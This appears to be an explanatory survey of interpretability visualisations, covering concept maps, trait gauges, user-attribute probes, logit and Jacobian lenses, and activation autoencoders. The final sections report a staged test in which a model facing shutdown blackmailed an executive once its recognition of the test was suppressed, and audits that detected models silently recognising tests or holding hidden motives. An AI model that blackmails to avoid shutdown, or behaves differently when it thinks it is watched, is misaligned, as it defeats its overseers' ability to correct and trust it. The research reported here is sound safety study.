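The two views can also lead to different interpretations. As Yan and colleagues moved through the layers of Gemma-2-2b, the UMAP plots changed from one dense cluster to two large ones and then to a more mixed picture. They interpret this as the model starting with broad representations, specialising in the middle layers and then integrating the results. But the ball mapper showed several smaller clusters in the middle layers, so the split into two may come more from UMAP than from the model.

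### When a map moves

Some displays draw activity over time, or across layers, as movement. *Semantic Pathway* (Singh and Mueller, 2025) shows the path of a token through the 12 layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The user picks a word the model generated, and the earlier words that received the most attention appear on the left in larger type. Clicking one of them draws its path, with a dot for its activation at each layer. Each activation has 768 numbers, which the tool reduces to two with t-SNE, a method similar to UMAP. Curved lines show attention from other words, and the path ends in a ring of candidate next words. For a prompt about rivers, the candidates around "water" include "life" and "food".

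The tool's Compare Mode draws the same earlier word twice, once for each of two generated words. In one example, the word "of" follows one path when the user selects "water" and a different path when the user selects "for". In GPT-2, adding a word after "of" can't change any activation at "of", because activations at one position can't depend on later positions. If the text before "of" stays the same, recomputing gives the same 768 numbers, apart from tiny rounding differences. Singh and Mueller say that earlier words shift as the text grows because the model recomputes its activations at each step, which doesn't fit how GPT-2 works.

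More likely, the tool fitted t-SNE again with a different set of points. With three of the four concepts on the map, the best arrangement is a triangle with sides of 1. When the fourth is added, a square may fit better, which would leave two of the original three 1.41 apart although nothing about them has changed. Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP also often start from partly random positions, so even the same data can come out rotated, mirrored or rearranged. Singh and Mueller do warn that t-SNE introduces distortions and that users should read distances and paths only qualitatively. For Compare Mode, comparing the two lists of 768 numbers directly would show whether "of" had changed at all.

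A designer can avoid false movement by fixing the projection in advance. The simplest way is to choose two directions, u and v, and place every activation x at the point (x·u, x·v), where the dot stands for the multiplying and adding described earlier. Identical activations then always land in the same place, and any movement reflects a real change. But some real changes become invisible. If the screen shows only the first two coordinates, the point doesn't move when an activation changes from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 5).

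An aligned projection refits the map for each frame, but either penalises movement away from the points' previous positions or rotates the new map to match the old one as closely as possible. This makes an animation easier to follow. However, a strong penalty can hold back a point that should have moved, so the designer has to weigh that error against false movement.

The dictionary behind a concept map doesn't change during a conversation, so the designer of a map beside a chat window can compute the layout once and let the features light up and fade in place. The distances would still be distorted, but in the same way throughout, so the user could learn where things are. A quick test for any animated map is to give it the same text twice, and if anything moves, the display is probably the cause.

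### Neurons or features

Semantic Pathway draws GPT-2's own activations. Maps of features draw the output of a second network applied to the model, because the people who make them assume that the model's own neurons mix too many concepts to label. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that this assumption, which he helped to establish, is mostly wrong.

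Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as proof that networks pack unrelated things together, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that the same neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. In language models, Cammarata finds that neurons often start with one job and take on related ones. A neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

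A "neuron pole" is the positive or negative side of a neuron's response. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. His Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

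The usual comparison is with 2023, when a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of neurons. The blogger Zvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't directly comparable. A closer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now puts the share of its neurons with one main meaning at about 70 per cent, based on a random sample of 500, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). But this figure still uses a different standard from the 2023 one, which counted 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons for which a short explanation by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in activity, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on neurons with mixed responses. Having one main meaning is an easier test to pass, because a neuron that has one can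 still do a good deal else.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a similar objection. According to IBTimes UK, he finds Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose and calls the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The Hindustan Times reports that he also worries about combinations of neurons. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when another neuron is also active, and labelling each one separately wouldn't reveal this.

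Other research gives Cammarata some support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for features that match single neurons in 13 transcoders, which are relatives of the sparse autoencoder that learn to imitate an MLP's step from input to output. Features that closely match a single neuron often account for about half of all feature activity in the later layers, but are usually much rarer in the early layers.

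Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained dictionaries of different sizes more than once and checked which features reappeared. In a dictionary of about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in another training run, and about half of those reproduced single neurons. The 22,000 accounted for nearly 14 per cent of activity, so much of the rest are probably rarely used features. Still, if the dictionaries behind concept maps behave similarly, two maps of the same model could have mostly different points. Pictures of neurons don't have this problem, because the neurons are part of the model itself.

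The case for dictionaries is strongest for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that each respond to one of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best dictionary feature was most active on the right phrase 75.6 per cent of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features when they were highly active, but less so when they were weakly active. So on a display with one light per neuron, a user could trust a bright light's label more than a dim one's. Dictionaries also reconstructed an MLP's output more accurately than neurons did, but neurons with a small trained correction were better at preserving the model's predictions.

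The dispute is also narrower than the essay's title suggests, since it concerns only neurons inside MLPs. ConceptViz and SAE Semantic Explorer map the residual stream, which has no neurons to label. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. She expects models to squeeze extra concepts into the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not into the MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If she is right, a designer could label the MLP rows of the Llama-2-7B image directly, but the residual stream rows would still need a dictionary.

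## Gauges that track a model's traits and its picture of the user

The designer of a gauge first picks a label, such as "empathy", and then looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that measures it, whereas a concept map starts with thousands of features that someone then has to label. The screen shows only a few readings with familiar names, so people without technical training can follow them. Some gauges measure the model's traits, and others measure its picture of the user.

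### Finding a direction for a trait

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) of the MIT Media Lab built gauges for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. For each trait, they had Claude Haiku 3.5 write five pairs of opposing system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. One empathy prompt asked for "compassion and genuine care", and its opposite told the model to stick to facts and dismiss the person's emotional state. Haiku also wrote 40 questions likely to bring out the difference, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job. Llama answered every question under all ten prompts, giving 400 responses. GPT-4.1-mini rated each response from 0 to 100 for empathy, and the team dropped any that didn't match its prompt.

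They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each response and over the responses in each group, and subtracted one group's average from the other's. For example, if the activations had two dimensions and the averages were (4, 5) for warm responses and (3, 2) for cold ones, the direction would be v = (4, 5) − (3, 2) = (1, 3). Subtracting largely cancels out whatever the two groups share, such as the topics of the questions. Consistent differences besides warmth remain, so if the warm responses were also longer, v might partly measure length.

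The trait score of a new activation a is

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

The numerator is the measurement described earlier, and ‖v‖² is v · v. For a = (2, 1) and v = (1, 3), the numerator is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 and the denominator is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, so the score is 0.5. The direction in the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8), had a length of 1, so it needed no division. Dividing by ‖v‖² makes v the unit, so adding v to any activation raises its score by 1.

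The formula doesn't specify which score should separate warm responses from cold ones. In the example, the average warm response scores 1.9 and the average cold one 0.9. The activation (2, 1) scores 0.5, which is colder than the average cold response, but a display that labels every positive score "empathetic" would give it that label too. This can happen because a score of zero means that the activation is at right angles to v, which needn't be halfway between warm and cold. Real activations often share a large common component, so the offset could matter in practice. Subtracting the score of the midpoint between the two averages, 1.4, would change 0.5 to −0.9. The published formulas for the Media Lab's displays don't include this subtraction, and the displays switch labels at zero.

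The method is easy to repeat for many traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applied it to 53 traits, then steered open models along each trait's direction to see how their behaviour changed.

### Why raw scores need rescaling

Raw scores for different traits can cover different ranges. Suppose a model's empathy score never exceeds 2 and its toxicity score never exceeds 0.5. A raw score of 0.5 is then a quarter of the maximum for empathy but the full maximum for toxicity, so showing both as bars of equal length would be misleading. Karny and colleagues therefore divided each positive score by the highest score they could produce for that trait, and each negative score by the absolute value of the lowest. To find those limits, they had Haiku write prompts that expressed each trait and its opposite as strongly as possible.

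A full bar therefore means that the score matches the most extreme case in the designers' own tests, not that the model is as toxic as a model can be. The two sides of the bar also have separate limits. If empathy scores range from −0.5 to 2, a change of 0.5 moves the bar a quarter of the way on the empathetic side and all the way on the other.

In the tests, shorter prompts also produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and the scores were stable only when the prompts were written in complete, punctuated sentences. Two people who asked for the same personality, one in a single sentence and the other in five, could see different readings. Karny and colleagues suggest that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but this explanation is odd because the score comes from the prompt's final token.

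### A chart of a chatbot's personality

The 2025 display shows people who are designing a custom chatbot what personality to expect before they talk to it. It uses the layer 20 activation at the end of their system prompt to draw eight pairs of opposite traits as a sunburst. The pairs cover empathy, sociality, encouragement, toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination, humour and formality. Coloured sectors in the inner ring group the traits as desirable, harmful or neutral, although the colours and trait names can mislead. In the outer ring, each trait has a wedge that extends further from the centre as its score rises. The outline gives a quick impression of the whole personality, and hovering over a wedge shows a definition and a percentage.

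Karny and colleagues checked the scores against new system prompts, which Haiku wrote to express each trait at levels from 1 to 5. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in scores explained by a straight-line relationship with the levels. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for five traits, but only 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination. The team explains the weaker fits by saying that hallucination is hard to produce on demand and that refusals may have left fewer usable examples for the safety-related traits. The chart still draws the hallucination wedge like the others, so users can't tell that it deserves less trust.

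A chart based on the system prompt alone also can't change as the conversation goes on. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) addressed this in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* with a display that updates after every user message. They switched to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because smaller models, including the one behind the first display, behaved too inconsistently. They also cut the list to six traits to avoid overwhelming users. They kept empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, and added romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

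The new display reads the activation at the last token of the user's message, before the model writes its reply, so the gauge is a forecast. If a reply turns hostile halfway through, the display can't show it until the user sends another message.

The chat is on the right of the screen and the sunburst is on the left. A drift panel below the sunburst tracks one trait through the conversation. Each turn adds a dot below the last one, placed between two opposites such as "sycophantic" and "honest", and a line joins the dots. Clicking a wedge in the sunburst switches the panel to that trait. Clicking an earlier dot brings back the sunburst from that turn and scrolls the chat to the message that came before the change.

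Six traits can change at once, so after each turn the display also highlights the one whose score has changed most since the previous turn. It switches the drift panel to that trait, adds a note such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" below the user's message, and makes the message, the dot and the wedge pulse gently.

These cues show sudden changes better than gradual ones. A trait that rises by 0.05 a turn gains 0.5 over ten turns, but it never triggers a cue if another trait changes more each turn. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the cues compare only the two most recent turns and suggest describing longer trends as well. The drift panel shows a gradual rise, but only while the user has that trait selected.

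### What the validation establishes

The fit for the new display was much better, with an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits at layer 11. To measure it, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 system prompts per trait, ten at each level from 1 to 10, and scored each prompt on 20 questions. The R² values may be a little high, because the team chose layer 11 for having the best average R² on the same data, and half of the questions came from the set used to build the directions. Refusals and rating errors had made the first directions for toxicity and sycophancy unreliable, so the team made a second attempt with more responses and a stronger model, GPT-4.1, to rate them.

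The check treats the trait level requested from Claude as Llama's true level. This is valid only if Claude writes a prompt that expresses the requested level and Llama behaves accordingly. Three people, one of them an author of the paper, tested the first step by rating 60 of the prompts. Their ratings differed from the requested levels by about one point out of ten on average, which is reasonable for such a subjective judgement. But the validation never compares the gauge's scores with how empathetic or toxic Llama's replies were, so it shows that the gauge tracks how strongly a system prompt expresses a trait, but not that it predicts behaviour. R² also can't show whether the gauge's zero is in the right place, because adding the same amount to every score leaves R² unchanged.

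Karny and colleagues preferred activations to a classifier that reads the replies because a model might give in to a user's bias without its text showing it. A gauge that detected this would be very useful, but a test in which the system prompt openly orders the model to be sycophantic can't show that a gauge detects hidden sycophancy.

A second test was closer to ordinary use. Claude wrote user messages meant to bring out each trait or its opposite, and the team measured how far each message moved the score. They ran the test with two system prompts, one for a helpful assistant and one for a bold character willing to role-play.

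| Pair of traits | Change with the assistant prompt | Change with the role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic / unempathetic | +0.66 / −0.12 | +0.69 / −0.06 |
| Robotic / human-like | +0.46 / −0.45 | +0.60 / −0.40 |
| Sophisticated / simplistic | +0.39 / −0.22 | +0.34 / −0.24 |
| Romantic / platonic | +0.37 / −0.01 | +0.29 / −0.10 |
| Toxic / respectful | +0.24 / −0.28 | +0.26 / −0.27 |
| Sycophantic / honest | +0.06 / −0.23 | +0.14 / −0.14 |

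Every average change was in the intended direction, which Karny and colleagues take as validation of the method. The result is weakest for sycophancy. With the assistant prompt, messages written to elicit it moved the score by only 0.06, less than a tenth of the change for empathy. Llama may have flattered the user very little, in which case the small change was accurate. Or the direction may mainly capture sycophancy requested in a system prompt and miss the kind prompted by a user's own messages. Having people rate the replies would help to decide between these explanations. Without such ratings, a steady sycophancy reading is weak evidence that a chatbot isn't flattering its user. Because the score moves so little, this trait will also seldom trigger a cue.

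The accuracy of the scores also matters for the experiment, because the team judged users' ratings against those scores.

### A single scale for the assistant's character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used the same kind of subtraction for one broad quality: how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. They had three open models play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, then subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average when the models answered as themselves.

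In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This drift was moderately linked to harm. In one test, a model's position after the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it answered a harmful request in the second, which accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant. A low reading is therefore a reason to look at the conversation more closely, but doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong. The reading also depended mostly on the user's latest message, so it may be a poor guide to the conversation as a whole.

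The public demonstration, *Assistant Axis* (Lu, 2026), places its normal and limited chats with Llama 3.3 70B on a scale from "Role-Play" to "Assistant". Visitors can open prepared conversations about isolation, sycophancy or tax fraud, or start their own. In the limited chat, the software keeps the reading from falling below a minimum. If the minimum is 5, for example, it adds 3 along the axis when the reading is 2 and does nothing when the reading is 7. With the best settings, Lu and colleagues cut harmful replies to prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering its scores on four tests of ability. Anthropic, which worked on the demonstration with Neuronpedia, puts the reduction at roughly 50 per cent.

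This setup gives better evidence for its gauge than a sunburst does. The second chat shifts the model along the same direction that produces the reading, so visitors can see whether this affects the replies.

### Reading the model's picture of its user

TalkTuner, the dashboard from Viégas and Wattenberg's laboratory, reads the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. Instead of subtracting averages, it uses probes, which *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* defines as

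p = σ(x · θ)

Here x is an activation of 5,120 numbers and θ is a list of weights that the probe learns from labelled examples. The function σ turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50 per cent, 2 into about 88 per cent and −2 into about 12 per cent. Each category has its own probe. The probe for adolescents, for example, separates them from every other age group. Because "male" and "female" have separate probes, both probabilities can be high or both can be low.

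The team needed conversations with known facts about the user to train the probes. They found no suitable collection, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate 13,900 conversations, each with a user of a given age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 infer the attribute from the conversation. Its answers matched the label 88 per cent of the time for age, 93 per cent for gender and 95 per cent for socioeconomic status, but it couldn't reliably judge education. The team also included non-binary users at first but dropped the category, partly because the generated data confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

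TalkTuner has two probes for each category, a reading probe and a control probe. For the reading probe, the software adds an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", after the user's last message and reads the activation at the sentence's final token. The control probe reads the activation at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers.

To test control, the team asked 30 questions for each attribute, choosing ones whose answers might depend on the user, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steering the model's picture of the user in opposite directions by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the model's activations. GPT-4 then had to match each answer to its intended user, which it could do half the time by guessing.

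| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probe: accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probe: accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading probe: successful steering | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probe: successful steering | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The reading probe works better as a gauge, but the control probe is better for steering the model. The team attributes this to the control probe having learned from activations where the model was preparing to carry out many different tasks, not only to describe the user. The added sentence prompts the model to consider the user's age, so the gauge shows what the model can infer when the text calls for an estimate. But the model may not use that estimate when answering a question about pasta.

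Every attribute on the dashboard starts as "unknown". As the conversation continues, the dashboard shows each attribute's most likely category and a percentage. A menu shows the other categories. The user can pin a bar at 100 or 0 per cent with the arrows beside it, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. Pinning shifts the model's activations by a fixed amount along the control probe's direction, so a pinned 100 per cent and a measured 100 per cent may correspond to quite different activations.

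Changing a chatbot's picture of the user can greatly change its answers. When someone asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the team set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. A user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that it depended on an assumption about their socioeconomic status.

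### Whether the probes found a picture of the user

High accuracy on the invented conversations is weak evidence that the model forms a picture of the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the same attributes without a language model, using only the short sequences of words and letters that appeared in each conversation. This classifier reached 98 per cent for age, 92 for gender, 97 for education and 96 for socioeconomic status, almost exactly matching the reading probes. A made-up child presumably talks about homework, for example, and a probe could pick up that vocabulary even if the model never forms any idea of the user's age.

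Probe accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which suggested to the TalkTuner team that the probes were doing more than picking up the raw text. But deeper layers could also make clues from the wording easier for a simple probe to read. Only a test on conversations whose wording doesn't give the attribute away can settle the question. As *How High Is 0.6?* also points out, its result doesn't rule out that the model has a picture of the user.

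*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested whether models retain demographic details that users state at the start of a conversation. It used probes and also measured how unexpected each possible description of the user was to the model. By the end of the conversation, the correct socioeconomic group was the least unexpected at least 99 per cent of the time for every model tested. For gender, the figure dropped to 69 per cent in Gemma. These results extend the evidence beyond Llama-2, but they show little about what a model infers when users don't state their details, because the statements were still in the context, where attention could reach them.

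The steering results are the best evidence for TalkTuner. A classifier that counts words can match the probes' accuracy, but word counts don't explain why pushing activations along a control direction changes the model's advice on flights. This change shows that the direction can influence an answer, but not how much it does so without intervention. The most accurate readings also come from a different direction than the one used for steering.

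In a study with 19 real users, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time after six turns. When it was wrong about a user, it may still have correctly shown how the model had classified them. One man saw that the dashboard listed him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses.

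## Grids and lists of words read from inside the model

A grid of words uses the model's own vocabulary, so it doesn't need traits chosen in advance, as a gauge does, or labels from another language model, as a concept map usually does. The model's final output step turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer's activation, as if that layer were the last.

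### The logit lens

For an activation h, the logit lens computes

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation to a standard size, W_U is the output step's table of weights with one row per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the activation is (1, 7), a common way to rescale it is to divide by the root mean square of its entries, √((1 + 49) / 2) = 5, which gives (0.2, 1.4). If the row for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the row for "France" is (0, 1), their scores are 0.2 and 1.4. With no other tokens in the vocabulary, the probabilities are about 23 and 77 per cent, so the lens ranks "France" first.

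Reading a word from the model at every token and layer produces a grid. In PatchLens, each row is a token of the prompt, each column is a layer, and each cell holds the top-ranked token, with darker shading for a higher probability. The last cell of the bottom row holds the model's actual prediction. Clicking a cell shows its ten highest-ranked tokens and highlights the cells above and to the left, which are the only ones that could have contributed to it. About 8 to 12 layers fit on the screen, so users of larger models have to collapse some.

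The words in a cell often aren't the model's predictions for the next word. For example, at layer 40 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the list for "um" in the Colosseum prompt includes "Rome", which the model produces only after the whole prompt. The token that the model predicts directly after "um" isn't in the top ten.

The early columns are the least reliable. The output step is made for the last layer, and earlier layers may store the same concept in a different pattern, which the lens then turns into unrelated words or fragments. The lens also cannot leave a cell blank. The probabilities always add up to one, so even random numbers would produce a top-ranked word.

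A cell can be misleading even when its word makes sense. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a high-ranking token. The prompt also has to suit the method. A prompt that stops at the end of a sentence tends to yield punctuation, and an answer of several tokens shows up as a fragment of a word.

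More accurate lenses exist, but they have to be fitted to each model separately. PatchLens uses the plain logit lens because it works on every model the tool's server offers and relies only on a step the model itself performs.

### What one patch proves

PatchLens lets users do activation patching by dragging one cell onto another. To make the patch described earlier, the user drags the layer-20 cell at "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower grid onto the layer-20 cell at "um" in the Colosseum grid. The dragged cell lists "France" first and "Paris" third. In the new grid, the inserted cell is blue, the later cells that changed are purple, and the final prediction is "Paris" instead of "Rome". Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with another teaching tool in a study of 61 non-experts.

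This shows that, in the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at that layer and position is enough to change the answer to "Paris", because nothing else that could have caused the change differs between the two runs.

Lincroft and colleagues go further and conclude that the output depended on the tokens the user read in the cell. The patch can't show this, because it copies the whole activation, 8,192 numbers in this model, not only the part that the lens displays as "France" or "Paris". The activation presumably also identifies the building, so later layers could get from the Eiffel Tower to Paris without using whatever made the lens display "France". A patch from a prompt about a building in Lyon would be a useful comparison, because the model would probably still answer "Paris" if the country alone mattered.

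A patch that leaves the answer unchanged is harder to interpret. The copied activation may lack the relevant information, or the model may be using a copy of the original information at another position. Researchers therefore repeat the patch across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts. PatchLens allows only one patch at a time to keep the idea clear for beginners.

### A heat map with a flow diagram

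*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar grid with a diagram that estimates where each prediction came from. The grid has a column for each token and runs upwards through the layers. By default, it decodes each layer with a blend of the input table, which turns tokens into activations, and the output table, which turns activations into tokens. A quarter of the way up, the blend is 75 per cent input table and 25 per cent output table. The blend makes the early layers more readable, but partly because they repeat the token the model has just read. Users can choose a different decoder from a menu, which may change the word in a cell.

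Brunello and colleagues asked a version of Mistral-7B, an open model, to reverse the number 13843234. The answer is 43234831, but the model wrote 43234381, with a 3 in place of the 8. In the grid, the wrong digit became probable about one layer later than the correct digits, and its cells stayed paler. The tool can also decode what a single block adds instead of the running sum. At around layer 29 of 32, the MLP's addition decoded as "8", so the correct digit had been available inside the model.

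The second display is a Sankey diagram, in which the width of a band shows how much flows from one point to another. InTraVisTo uses the width to estimate influence. If an MLP adds a vector of length 1 to an activation of length 9, the diagram gives the MLP 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent, of the flow. This share measures the size of the addition rather than its effect, since later layers might ignore a large addition and a small one might decide between two close candidates. The MLP that had produced the 8 received 1.7 per cent of the flow, compared with at least 1.8 per cent for the other contributions at that layer, a difference that does little to explain the error.

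InTraVisTo also lets users replace part of an activation with the direction for a token of their choice. When Brunello and colleagues inserted an 8, the model wrote 432348313, which put the digits in the right order but added another 3 at the end. This shows that the output depends on that activation, but it doesn't confirm their explanation of the mistake, because inserting an 8 would probably make the model write an 8 whatever the cause.

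### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, addressed the logit lens's weakness in earlier layers. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, either next or later on. They built it mainly for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and calculate how a tiny change to each number in one activation would change each number in the last layer, at the same position and at every later one. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
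2. Average the tables over all positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, which gives one table, J, for each layer.
3. To read an activation, multiply it by the J for its layer and apply the model's usual output step.

The formula is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

If J left every activation unchanged, the Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens. If the activation is again (1, 7) and the rows for "spider" and "web" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the logit lens puts "web" first. But if the later layers swap the two numbers on average, J h is (7, 1) and the Jacobian lens puts "spider" first. J is averaged over many texts because, in any single text, an activation may affect the output for reasons specific to that text.

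On a question whose answer was "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but in earlier layers it gave fragments such as "vah". Gurnee and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which researchers train to predict the model's final output. It showed "red" from about 38 per cent of the way through the model, which hid the intermediate steps.

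Of the three, the Jacobian lens is the worst at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a display of intermediate steps is of little use if it shows the answer instead. But in roughly the first third of the model, even the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise. They don't know whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read what is there.

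### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a more precise test of the displayed words than patching a whole activation. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. They then measured how much of each activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If those directions were the first two coordinates, the activation (5, 1, 4) would become (1, 5, 4). After the swap, the model answered "6".

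The swap might have changed the answer directly, if the direction for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept, the animal, with swaps of the answer itself. The animal swaps took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it computes the number of legs.

On 50 questions of this type, the swap gave the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A more demanding test applied the same swap, such as "France" for "China", to questions about capitals, languages and continents. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101. The swap failed mostly where the lens had shown the original word only weakly,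 so a faint word on such a display deserves less trust.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions, usually up to 25, can account for. It makes up at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, but it has far more influence on multi-step questions than its size suggests. In a test with 90 questions, they represented each unspoken concept without using the lens, then split that representation into the part inside the J-space and the much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when they prevented the change from spreading into the J-space.

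The "global workspace" in the paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible once many parts of the brain can use it. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to such a workspace but take no position on whether a model has experiences.

### Reading a list of active words

The research display for the Jacobian lens is again a grid of tokens and layers, where users can pin a word and follow its rank. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it wrote only the numbers, but "halfway" and "done" appeared in the grid as it counted. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Neuronpedia hosts an interactive demonstration that lets anyone read such words from open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. This access matters because the main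 results come from Anthropic's own models, whose activations outsiders can't examine.

A word in the list may play no part in what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language's name inside the model. When they changed "Spanish" to "French", the model identified the language as French, and its answer for a famous author who wrote in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so the list couldn't have shown a reader when the model was using it.

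The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the list. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked it how long a line was.

Related words can also make the lists misleading. When the model had read only the word "shark", the list contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, the list was full of animal names, including some that hadn't appeared in the text so far. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was representing the category through the words that belong to it. A user who saw "whale" could easily conclude that the model was considering whales in particular.

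The list also has no grammar, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a statement that spiders have eight legs or from a question about whether they do. Each entry is a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Some lists make no sense to a human reader. A variant called the template lens covers about 12,700 whole words and can show "blackmail", but it sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the answer, as the tuned lens does.

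Despite these limits, the lists have revealed things that a model's replies left out. In one staged test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for these and similar words. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning described the scenario as a test fell from 71 per cent to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. The directions for these words had therefore been affecting the model's behaviour.

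### Turning activations back into sentences

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace the list with prose. They use two additional language models. An activation verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and an activation reconstructor predicts the original activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructions close to the original, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions. Anthropic says that the descriptions are uninformative and the reconstructions inaccurate at first, but that both improve with training.

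Anthropic uses these autoencoders to test models before release. Noqta (2026) reports that, in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they flagged signs that the model had recognised a test without saying so in about 16 per cent of tasks involving destructive code and 26 per cent of coding benchmark prompts. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was under 1 per cent. Auditing agents with access to the descriptions identified a model's hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with under 3 per cent for the alternatives.

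The difference between tests and real conversations shows that the verbalizer doesn't mention testing in every description. But the difference could arise even if Opus 4.6 didn't recognise the tests. Test prompts often look artificial, and the verbalizer, itself a language model, might infer from traces of such a prompt that it was a test. Removing the relevant directions and checking whether behaviour changes, as in the blackmail scenario, gives stronger evidence than a description alone.

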